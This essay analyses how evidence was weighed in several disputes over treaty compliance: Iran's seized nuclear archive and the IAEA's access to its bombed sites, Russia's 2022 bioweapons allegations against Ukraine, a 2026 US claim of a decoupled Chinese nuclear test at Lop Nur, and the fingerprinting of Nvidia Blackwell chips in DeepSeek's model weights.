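In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large store of Iranian nuclear records, on paper and on discs, from a warehouse in Tehran. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, displayed some of them on 30 April and said they proved that Iran had lied about its weapons work. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 conclusions. Such an archive gives outsiders more to examine than electronic copies do, but the evidence had again reached them through a hostile government, and Iran again denied that it was genuine.

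In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at locations that Iran had never declared, including some that Israel had publicly named or that the archive reportedly pointed to, and found particles of man-made uranium at several of them. Iran could check this evidence more easily than the file, because it could visit the same sites, take its own samples and offer an explanation without putting any informant at risk. The particles did not show that Iran had built a weapon or tried to, but its safeguards agreement required it to explain where the uranium had come from and where it had gone, whatever its intentions.

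The agency did not regard Iran's explanations as adequate. On 12 June 2025 its Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. As with North Korea in 1993, the Board could make this finding without deciding whether there was a bomb programme.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the war. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were struck during the twelve-day conflict and again in a new war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed facilities since June 2025. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, is for 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that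 in September 2026 the agency could not say how much was left, in what form or where.

On 13 November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At the Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). In the previous quarter inspectors had worked only at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran cited its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect and held the victim responsible, according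 to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

Najafi is right that the bombing interrupted the inspections, and inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose its next targets. But Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, calls access a legal obligation, and the attacks did not end the safeguards agreement. Without inspections, the governments that bombed the sites are again among the main sources of claims about what Iran has kept. A cash reward will bring in more such claims, including from people with Curveball's reasons to invent them.

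## Russia's 2022 claims about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, less than two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. The convention has no inspectors, whereas IAEA inspectors could ask to look when North Korea and Iran were accused, because both countries had agreed to let the agency check their nuclear material. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could call meetings there to present its case.

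### What Russia alleged

On 6 March Russia's defence ministry said its forces had found signs of an "emergency clean-up" of a military biological programme paid for by the Pentagon. On 11 March Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that Ukraine had at least 30 laboratories where scientists were using synthetic biology to make plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, he added that Ukraine had sent blood serum from Slavic people to an American army institute, and that some biological agents can target particular ethnic groups.

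Russia said it had obtained its evidence from Ukrainian laboratories during the "special military operation", its name for the invasion. The dossier eventually ran to more than 300 pages, according to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. Two of Russia's submissions to the UN describe the main items. Nebenzia (2022), in *Letter dated 1 April 2022*, passed on a briefing by General Igor Kirillov, who headed the army's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance* (2022) made the case to the Convention's members. They cite:

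- a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry, and a 2018 plan for American aid to four Ukrainian military laboratories
- a survey of an anti-plague institute in Odesa, which held 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax
- descriptions of projects on diseases carried by migratory birds and bats
- ethics papers for a study that took blood samples from volunteers
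- a letter of December 2021 in which a Ukrainian company asked the maker of Bayraktar drones whether they could carry aerosol sprayers of more than 20 litres
- an American patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes
- a 2017 memo from the Kherson office of Ukraine's own security service, warning that the Pentagon's contractor wanted control of laboratories whose research could help to create biological weapons.

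Russia kept changing its account of who was responsible. On 11 March Nebenzia said that Kyiv was carrying out the programme with American support. A week later he told the Council that the United States ran it and kept Ukraine "in the dark". By the end of the month Kirillov was accusing Ukraine of developing the means to deliver germ weapons.

### The answers

The United States acknowledged paying for laboratory work in Ukraine. In 1991 it had started a programme to keep Soviet weapons and the scientists who made them from ending up in other countries, and it later extended the programme to laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Council that Russia had taken part in such cooperation for nearly two decades. She denied that the United States supported any biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Nebenzia replied with proof of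 American funding, which did not contradict her denial.

Ukraine's ambassador told the Council that his country ran its health system in line with its treaty obligations. Ukrainian scientists had destroyed some of their strains when the invasion began. Zanders reports that they were following advice from the World Health Organization, which feared that an attack or untrained soldiers might release the strains.

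Zanders also found that many of the papers Russia called classified had been on public websites for years, including the site of the American embassy in Kyiv. A Bulgarian journalist had published copies of some of them before the invasion. Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at the Convention's meetings, so he is not a neutral party, but anyone can check whether a document was already online. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a brief from the Bioweapons Disinformation Monitor, reported that the UN, independent media and independent experts had found no sign that the laboratories were used for anything other than peaceful purposes.

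The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 11 March 2022 that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. On 18 March she added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, according to the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). Her office gave the same answer in May and October.

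Nebenzia correctly objected that the UN "cannot know" about secret programmes, because the people who run them do not report them. The Soviet Union had hidden a large germ-weapons programme after joining the Convention. Nakamitsu's office would probably have given the same answer whether or not Ukraine had such a programme, so its statement was weak evidence that Ukraine had none, though Zanders thinks it carried great weight with the Council's members. But the UN's inability to detect a secret programme was not evidence that one existed, and Russia still had to provide that evidence.

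### What the papers could show

The Convention bans germs, including anthrax and cholera, only when they are held in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nearly everything a biological laboratory does is dual-use, so a violation depends on the purpose and the amount. Critics could therefore accept most of Russia's documents as genuine and argue that an ordinary public health programme would have produced the same papers.

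The argument that the documents were consistent with peaceful work was strong for most of the dossier. The 2005 agreement was meant to prevent the spread of germs and expertise that could be used in weapons. Russia pointed out that the agreement made information about the work sensitive by default and let the United States receive copies of the strains. Such terms would suit a weapons programme, but also a programme meant to keep dangerous germs away from thieves.

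Russia argued that the Odesa collection was too large for a country without recent mass outbreaks of cholera or anthrax. But an anti-plague institute exists to study such diseases, and Russia described the collection as test tubes, many holding the same strains. Neither Russian submission describes equipment for growing bacteria in bulk.

Russia treated the choice of germs as suspicious whether or not they fit local conditions. In March, Nebenzia said that American military biologists were interested in certain germs because they occurred naturally in both Ukraine and Russia, so an attack could pass for a natural outbreak. In September, Russia complained that the laboratories were studying germs that did not match Ukraine's main health problems. American analysts had reasoned similarly about Iraq's aluminium tubes, taking the close match with a declared rocket as a sign of a good cover story.

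Kirillov treated the ethics papers in the same way. They required researchers to report a volunteer's death within 24 hours, and he asked what life-threatening tests this meant. Rules for research on people commonly require such reports, even for low-risk studies. He acknowledged that the research programme involved only standard blood sampling, then suggested that this might be "the tip of the iceberg" and that researchers might be infecting the volunteers, though he cited nobody who had been infected.

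The patent was even weaker evidence. Russia argued that the mosquito drone must exist because American law requires a patent to fully describe an actual machine, but the law requires only a description good enough for others to make the invention. The inventor does not have to build it. The patent also had no connection with Ukraine's laboratories.

Two items deserved more attention. The company had asked a Turkish manufacturer about sprayers, which could be a means of delivering a biological agent, something a public health programme does not need. But farmers also spray crops from the air, and Kirillov produced neither a reply from the manufacturer nor a sprayer. The Kherson memo, if genuine, came from Ukraine's own security service, which had no obvious reason to help Russia. It warned that foreigners might gain control of laboratories whose research "can be used" to create weapons, but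 it did not report that anyone was making one.

With an army approaching, a laboratory violating the treaty would destroy its strains, and so would a careful one that was complying. The likelihood ratio for that evidence is therefore close to one, as it is for the agreement, the bird studies and the collection. More documents of the same kind would barely change the odds of a violation. Norway's delegation reviewed the documents and concluded that, if anything, they pointed to a legitimate peaceful purpose.

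Russia presented its evidence more openly than Powell had, since much of his depended on sources he could not reveal. Russia circulated its papers, which named officials, contractors and project numbers, and Nebenzia invited journalists to ask a Pentagon official whether the signatures on them were hers. Outsiders could therefore test the claims within days, and they found that genuine papers did not support Russia's conclusion. The meaning of the signed papers mattered much more than whether the signatures were authentic. The dispute over Powell's aluminum tubes had also been about the purpose of real objects.

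### A consultation that needed everyone's agreement

The Convention's only routine check is a yearly report in which members describe their own laboratories, and in 2022 only 99 of the 184 members sent one. If one member has doubts about another, Article V obliges them to consult, and any member can ask for a formal consultative meeting. Russia's request led to the second such meeting. Cuba had asked for the first in 1997, after alleging that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest, and that meeting ended without a conclusion.

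Russia had taken its accusations to the Council three times before 13 June, when it sent the United States written questions and gave it ten days to reply. The United States answered that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and offered to respond within 30 days of getting legible copies. Russia rejected this and on 29 June asked for the meeting.

The meeting opened briefly on 26 August and did its main work in private from 5 to 9 September, with 89 members and Syria, which had signed the Convention but not ratified it. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) (BWC stands for Biological Weapons Convention) records that Ukraine and the United States replied to Russia, that 42 members made national statements, and that "no consensus was reached". It does not describe how opinion divided. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, worked this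 out from the statements and working papers that governments published:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | Russia |
| Did not allege one, but thought Russia had raised questions that needed answers | 8, including China, Iran and Syria |
| Rejected the allegations | 42, besides the United States and Ukraine |
| Took neither side and supported the consultation process | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |

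A single EU statement covered 35 of the 42 states, so the count does not represent 42 separate investigations. But it is significant that none of the governments friendliest to Russia would say the Convention had been broken.

The meeting could not have settled the dispute, whatever the evidence, because any conclusion needed consensus and both the accuser and the accused had a say. Zanders recalls that the legal expert Jozef Goldblat pointed out in 1972 that consultation is unnecessary between friendly countries and does not work between countries at war.

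Russia's conduct suggests it did not expect to be persuaded. Zanders reports that its delegation kept raising new issues after the Americans and Ukrainians had answered the ones they knew about. On the first day of the September session, it was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. A government with real suspicions might also have doubted the answers, but it would have had reason to hear them before deploring the outcome.

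### The vote of 2 November

Article VI of the Convention lets a member that finds another in breach lodge a complaint with the Security Council, with "all possible evidence confirming its validity". Russia became the first country to use it on 24 October 2022, when it proposed a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's fifteen members, which would report by 30 November. Russia and the United States would both have had seats, but Ukraine, which was not on the Council, would not. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) notes that this would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered under the Convention.

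Russia's draft resolution needed at least nine votes to pass. On 2 November it got two, from Russia and China. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members all abstained: Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), gives their reasons.

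Ireland and Norway thought Russia had offered no credible evidence, and Albania called the claims uncorroborated. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation, and also thought only further assessment by competent institutions could settle the matter. Brazil thought the conditions for an inquiry had not yet been met. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent. India and Kenya spoke of protecting peaceful biological cooperation. China thought the United States and Ukraine had not fully answered Russia's questions in September, and that an investigation was reasonable.

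Mexico made the most detailed objection. It did not oppose Council investigations of such complaints, and it cited UNMOVIC, whose mandate the Council had set out in great detail, as a good example. But it thought that nobody could set up a commission, investigate and report in 28 days, and that a party to the war could not also act as judge.

According to Zanders, the ten abstaining states had agreed in advance to abstain together, so the result hid differences between those who thought the accusation false and those who objected to the procedure.

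Lawyers also disagreed about whether the vote was procedural. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so if setting up an inquiry is procedural, nine members could order one into an American or Russian laboratory over that country's objection. Zanders argues that the vote was procedural, partly because the Council's president announced that the draft had failed for lack of votes and did not mention a veto. That is weak support, since any draft with only two votes fails for lack of votes. At least one permanent member's lawyers considered the matter substantive.

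### What the refusal to investigate proved

After the vote, Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that Russia's questions remained regardless of the result. His point was fair but limited. The Council has no rules of evidence, and a vote against an inquiry does not establish what happened in a laboratory.

But Russia treated the refusal as evidence for its claims. Polyanskiy said before the vote that Western countries were afraid of a commission, and in September Russia had written that American secrecy and neglect of its claims "confirm their validity". A refusal could support that conclusion only if an innocent government would probably have accepted the inquiry. An innocent government had good reasons to reject this one, because the accuser would have had a seat on the commission and the commission would have had less than a month to do its work. Diplomats from several Council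 members had suggested a clearer mandate and structure, but Russia reportedly did not take up the suggestion.

Zanders notes that the Council's Western members attacked Russia's motives more than its evidence, and argued that Russia would reject any finding it disliked. It probably would have, but a credible inquiry could still have informed undecided governments. Investigators would have struggled to rely on papers and samples from laboratories under Russian occupation, because nobody could have shown that the Russians had not tampered with them. But Ukraine still held the military laboratories that Russia had named in Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv and Kharkiv, and a neutral team could have visited them with Ukraine's permission. By then, though, the war and the destruction of strains would have left the team less to find.

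The Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia had not alleged any use. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol with inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Russia's complaint that Washington had blocked verification therefore had some basis. Brazil, India and Mexico all called for a verification mechanism when they explained their abstentions.

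Members made little progress at the Convention's review conference that December. Russia would not accept any mention in the final document of the outcomes of the consultative meeting and the Council vote, and the conference ended without a review of how the treaty was working. In August 2023 Russia submitted its questions again and said it could reopen the consultations whenever it had new evidence.

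## The 2026 US claim of a Chinese nuclear test

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans nuclear tests has a worldwide network of sensors that belongs to no single state. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion more than five years earlier, and others could compare the claim with the network's recordings from the day of the alleged test.

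### The accusation

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by "decoupling", which weakens the shock that an explosion sends through the ground, and had been preparing for tests with planned yields "in the hundreds of tons" of TNT (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He presented no evidence. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired the day before, and he cited the alleged Chinese tests to explain why President Trump had ordered American testing "on an equal basis" the previous autumn.

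The United States was suspicious of China's test site at Lop Nur, in the western desert, before the 2026 claim. The State Department reported in 2019 that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, but it did not conclude that China had broken the ban. TWZ noted that the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention a Chinese test like the one DiNanno described.

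On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw released some data. According to the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), he said that station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. A reporter pointed out that DiNanno had accused China only of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and asked whether China had carried any out. Yeaw had nothing to add, and said it was impossible to tell the yield of the 2020 explosion.

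China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, Liang reported. American officials had linked the accusation to resuming US tests. But an accusation can be true even if a government has a motive for making it, and China offered no other explanation for the signal. No other government had confirmed the claim when Yeaw spoke, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

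### How the network listens

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, which has 307 of its planned 337 facilities in operation. Some detect sound in the oceans or the atmosphere, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Seismic stations, which record ground shaking, are the main means of detecting underground tests.

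A seismometer also picks up wind, traffic and the sea, so many stations use an array, a group of instruments spread over a few hundred metres to 40 kilometres. Computers line up the recordings and add them together, which strengthens a real signal while random noise partly cancels out. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives the improvement as the square root of the number of instruments. An array of 16 can therefore detect a signal about a quarter as strong as one instrument could, though the improvement is slightly smaller in practice.

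Software compares the average shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one, and flags a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It then looks for signals at several stations with arrival times that fit a single source, and analysts review the results.

Analysts tell explosions from earthquakes mainly by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Mines usually set off a row of charges with short delays, which leaves a distinctive seismic pattern.

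A seismic record can't show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion pushes on the rock in the same way. The best proof is radioactive material that has leaked out, and Yeaw cited none. He nevertheless said it was "pretty obvious" from the seismic graphs that the event had been supercritical, meaning that it involved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

### Hiding a blast in a cavity

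The network was designed to detect underground tests with yields above 1,000 tons of TNT, and in practice it can detect them down to about 500 tons, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German research institute. That is about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network also picks up much smaller events, but often too faintly for analysts to identify them.

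The 2020 signal was very faint for a nuclear test. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) reported that China's ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so even the weakest of those tests produced waves about 140 times as large as those recorded in 2020.

The State Department estimated that a 10-ton nuclear explosion would give a signal of this size, as would about 5 tons of ordinary explosive (New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). As a rule of thumb, magnitude rises by about three-quarters of a unit for each tenfold increase in yield, so if 10 tons gives 2.75, 500 tons gives about 4.0. Kitov found that the organisation's catalogue of events for this part of China is complete only above about 4.0, which fits the 500-ton limit well.

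The 10-ton estimate assumes that rock was packed tightly around the explosive, so that the blast crushed the rock nearby and much of the energy went into strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. If the pressure on them is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the waves are much weaker. A spherical cavity works best. Kitov estimates that muffling a 1,000-ton explosion this way would require a radius of roughly 20 metres, which would mean digging out some 33,000 cubic metres of rock.

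The 2020 signal could therefore have come from explosions of very different sizes:

| Setting | Factor by which the signal shrinks | Yield that would look like 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 50–100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 200–400 tons |
| Cavity in salt, best result on record | 70 | 700 tons |

Liang took the figures for hard rock and salt from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, and noted that China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, and Kitov points out that such a leak would expose a test that seismometers had missed.

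### What the records could show

The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. Floyd (2026) said that the network had found no event on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this. After Yeaw gave a time, Floyd (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and this data alone was not enough "to assess the cause of these events with confidence". The two statements are compatible, because the network can detect an event that analysts cannot identify as a test. But a listener who heard only the first could easily have thought that the records contradicted the Americans.

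Yeaw had some reason to complain about this. He said that the organisation declared after Trump's announcement on testing that its network could detect any test anywhere, and that it acknowledged limits only after DiNanno's speech.

Liang reported that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, released its own analysis on 19 February. NORSAR said it had found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18, with strong compressional waves compared with the shear waves, as an explosion would produce. It added that natural earthquakes can look similar, particularly when the observations come from a single good station, and that it could not locate the signal precisely. It concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

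Other checks were less informative. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis found no sign of a test in public seismic data, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), but he looked before Yeaw had released the time of the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez found in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the claim.

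Kitov used a more sensitive method, which searches the records for signals that match those of known events, called templates, and can detect sources about ten times weaker. It found 30 events in the region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The organisation's reviewed list had only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. A more sensitive method finds more events for the same reason that extra satellite passes over Iraq in 2002 found more trucks. Most of Kitov's events occurred during working hours and in places with a record of activity, which suggested mining and industry. He did not identify any as a test. But his templates came from events recorded since 2003, years after China's last announced explosion, so the search was poorly suited to finding a blast in a tunnel at Lop Nur.

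Recordings of earlier tests at Lop Nor are better templates. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004) gives precise locations for 19 Chinese underground tests from 1976 to 1996, 6 of them in tunnels. Liang cites a 2020 report from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, according to which such recordings might let the network detect new tests at the same site with yields as low as a few tons.

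SWP made the strongest case for the American reading, while conceding that the evidence was inconclusive. It interpreted the second signal as the collapse of the cavity's roof. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, but the positions Floyd gave are about 59 kilometres apart. Locations for such faint events may be wrong by a wide margin, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but it does not support one. SWP also argued that 200 to 400 tons was too much for the non-nuclear experiments the treaty allows, but that figure assumes a large cavity. Without one, a few tons of ordinary explosive would account for the signal.

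### How much silence proves

Floyd's first statement would have been strong evidence against a large test and was almost worthless against a small, hidden one. Suppose the odds that China tested on a given day are even, and the network hardly ever reports a test that did not happen. The detection rates here are invented for illustration:

- A 1,000-ton explosion packed in rock has a 95 per cent chance of being identified. If the network reports nothing, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 per cent.
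- A 300-ton explosion in a large cavity looks like one of about 10 tons and has a 2 per cent chance of being identified. If the network reports nothing, the odds fall only to 98 to 100, a probability of 49.5 per cent.

For the same reason, the network's failure to identify a test does not support the accuser's claim that one took place but was hidden too well for the network to identify.

The faint signal at 9:18 is some evidence for the claim, but its weight depends on how American officials arrived at that time, which they have not disclosed. If an informant or an intercept had already given them the time, the match is striking, because with 12 events in a day spread evenly across Kitov's region, the chance that one would fall within a minute of a time fixed beforehand is under 2 per cent. If they had only the date, or searched old records for something suspicious and then announced when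 it happened, a match was much more likely to occur by chance.

A Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion came from circumstantial evidence or from intelligence. "What I can tell you today is what I've already told you," he replied, and he encouraged other countries' seismologists to look at the data. This was more than Powell had offered for most of his exhibits, since anyone with the recordings could test the seismic part of the claim. Outsiders could not examine any other evidence the Americans had, though SWP accepted that protecting sources was an understandable reason for withholding it.

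### No inspection

Inspectors might have settled the dispute by looking for radioactive traces, disturbed ground or the cavity itself. The treaty provides for such visits and for consultations between governments. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Geneva conference on 23 February that the treaty includes them to deal with disputes over events below the network's limits. But nobody can use them until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China, the two parties to this dispute, have signed but not ratified, as have Egypt, Iran and Israel. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

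The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts that anyone could verify Russian and Chinese compliance. Yeaw still held that view in 2026, saying that if a state can learn a lot from tests too small to detect, the treaty becomes "a fig leaf". His objection applies more to the sensors alone than to the sensors combined with inspections. But an inspection would have had to happen soon after the event, because xenon-133, one of the gases that inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. That evidence would have vanished by the time Washington named a date, although longer-lived traces would remain underground.

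China has made outside checks harder. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that China has restricted the flow of data from the network's stations on its territory. China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. In July 2026 CNN reported that China had held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who had studied underground nuclear tests, on spying charges since November 2024 (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*). His supporters say the detention is wrongful.

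### Talks and a test explosion

By September the two governments were holding confidential talks about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). The blast imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The recordings should give analysts a known example to compare with the 2020 signal. The experiment also illustrates why analysts have difficulty identifying a nuclear test, since ordinary explosives could imitate one.

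In early October, news outlets reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the visits. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that China had raised the idea first, in meetings earlier in the year, and that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Somebody would have to visit the tunnels at Lop Nur to learn what happened there in June 2020.

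## Two American claims about Chinese AI in 2026

The dispute over Lop Nur concerned a treaty that both governments had signed, and a network independent of both had recorded data on the day in question. The American accusations about Chinese AI in 2026 involved no such treaty or network. On 23 February an unnamed American official accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a model on American chips that Washington bars from China. On 8 September three American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other firms of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. By December outsiders had found good evidence for part of the first claim, but the accusers still held most of the evidence for the second.

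### The Blackwell claim

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, unsettled financial markets in early 2025 by releasing models that rivalled some of the best American ones. Companies train such models on thousands of specialised processors, and the American firm Nvidia makes the most sought-after ones. US export controls bar Nvidia from shipping its Blackwell processors to China.

Reuters reported the accusation in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). A "senior Trump administration official" told the agency that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that the company would remove the technical signs of American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

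Powell had at least put his own name to his claims and described some of his sources in outline. Here the official was anonymous and the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not judge the official's access, record or motives. The motives may have mattered, because Washington was divided over chip sales. In December 2025 Trump had agreed to let Chinese firms buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but shipments had stalled over the conditions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling to China made Chinese rivals such as Huawei less eager to catch up. Opponents of the sales used the new claim at once. Chris McGuire, a former White House official under President Biden, told Reuters it showed that exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. The leak helped McGuire's side of the dispute, so it would be a little more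 credible if the official was on the other side.

The prediction about removing the signs was reasonable, since a company with smuggled chips would want to hide them. But it also meant that examining the model could not refute the claim, because traces of Blackwells would confirm the accusation and their absence would look like the cover-up the official had predicted. American analysts had similarly defended their theory of the aluminium tubes by calling the rocket a cover story.

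Reuters described the official's statement as the government's confirmation of an earlier report by The Information, a technology news site. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), that report relied on unnamed sources, who said the chips first went to data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After the server makers had inspected the installations, the sources said, smugglers took the machines apart and shipped them to China. The official's statement independently corroborates the report only if The Information's sources were not American officials drawing on the same intelligence, and outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

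DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia had earlier dismissed the smuggling story, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, though it had an obvious interest in the story being wrong. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to politicising trade. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told reporters she was not aware of the specific case, according to a report on MEXC. Neither the embassy nor Mao said whether DeepSeek had Blackwells.

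### What the published model revealed

The official had expected the model within about a week, but DeepSeek released it, as V4, in April. DeepSeek had said it trained an earlier model, V3, on 2,048 of Nvidia's older H800 chips. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not name the chips used to train V4, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The council adds that DeepSeek tuned V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, but running a finished model differs from training one.

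DeepSeek's silence about the chips fits the official's prediction, but it is weak evidence. A company that had rented Blackwells legally might also have kept quiet, because naming American chips would have annoyed a government that wanted it to use Chinese ones.

DeepSeek did publish V4's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. On 12 November, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that these numbers contained traces of Blackwell hardware. It was published by Unemployment Labs, a small nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

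The traces come from the moment before training starts, when a developer fills the model with pseudo-random numbers that a fixed formula generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip splits this job among its processing units, and the number of units affects where each number ends up. Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, has 132 units in the versions that matter here, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) compares the split to writers filling a row of boxes. With 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 he fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. Training then overwrites most of the numbers, but a few stay almost unchanged, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training data.

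DePue's group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout to see which reproduced the surviving pattern. Chance alone should have given a best match of about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. The best matches for the six models with Blackwell traces, two of them versions of V4, ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, sells a chip that a developer could configure to leave the same layout. For the smaller version, V4-Flash, the group ruled this out by checking 377 values that would differ between the two companies' chips. The weights matched Nvidia's results in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The group could not rule out AMD for the larger V4-Pro but thought it very unlikely.

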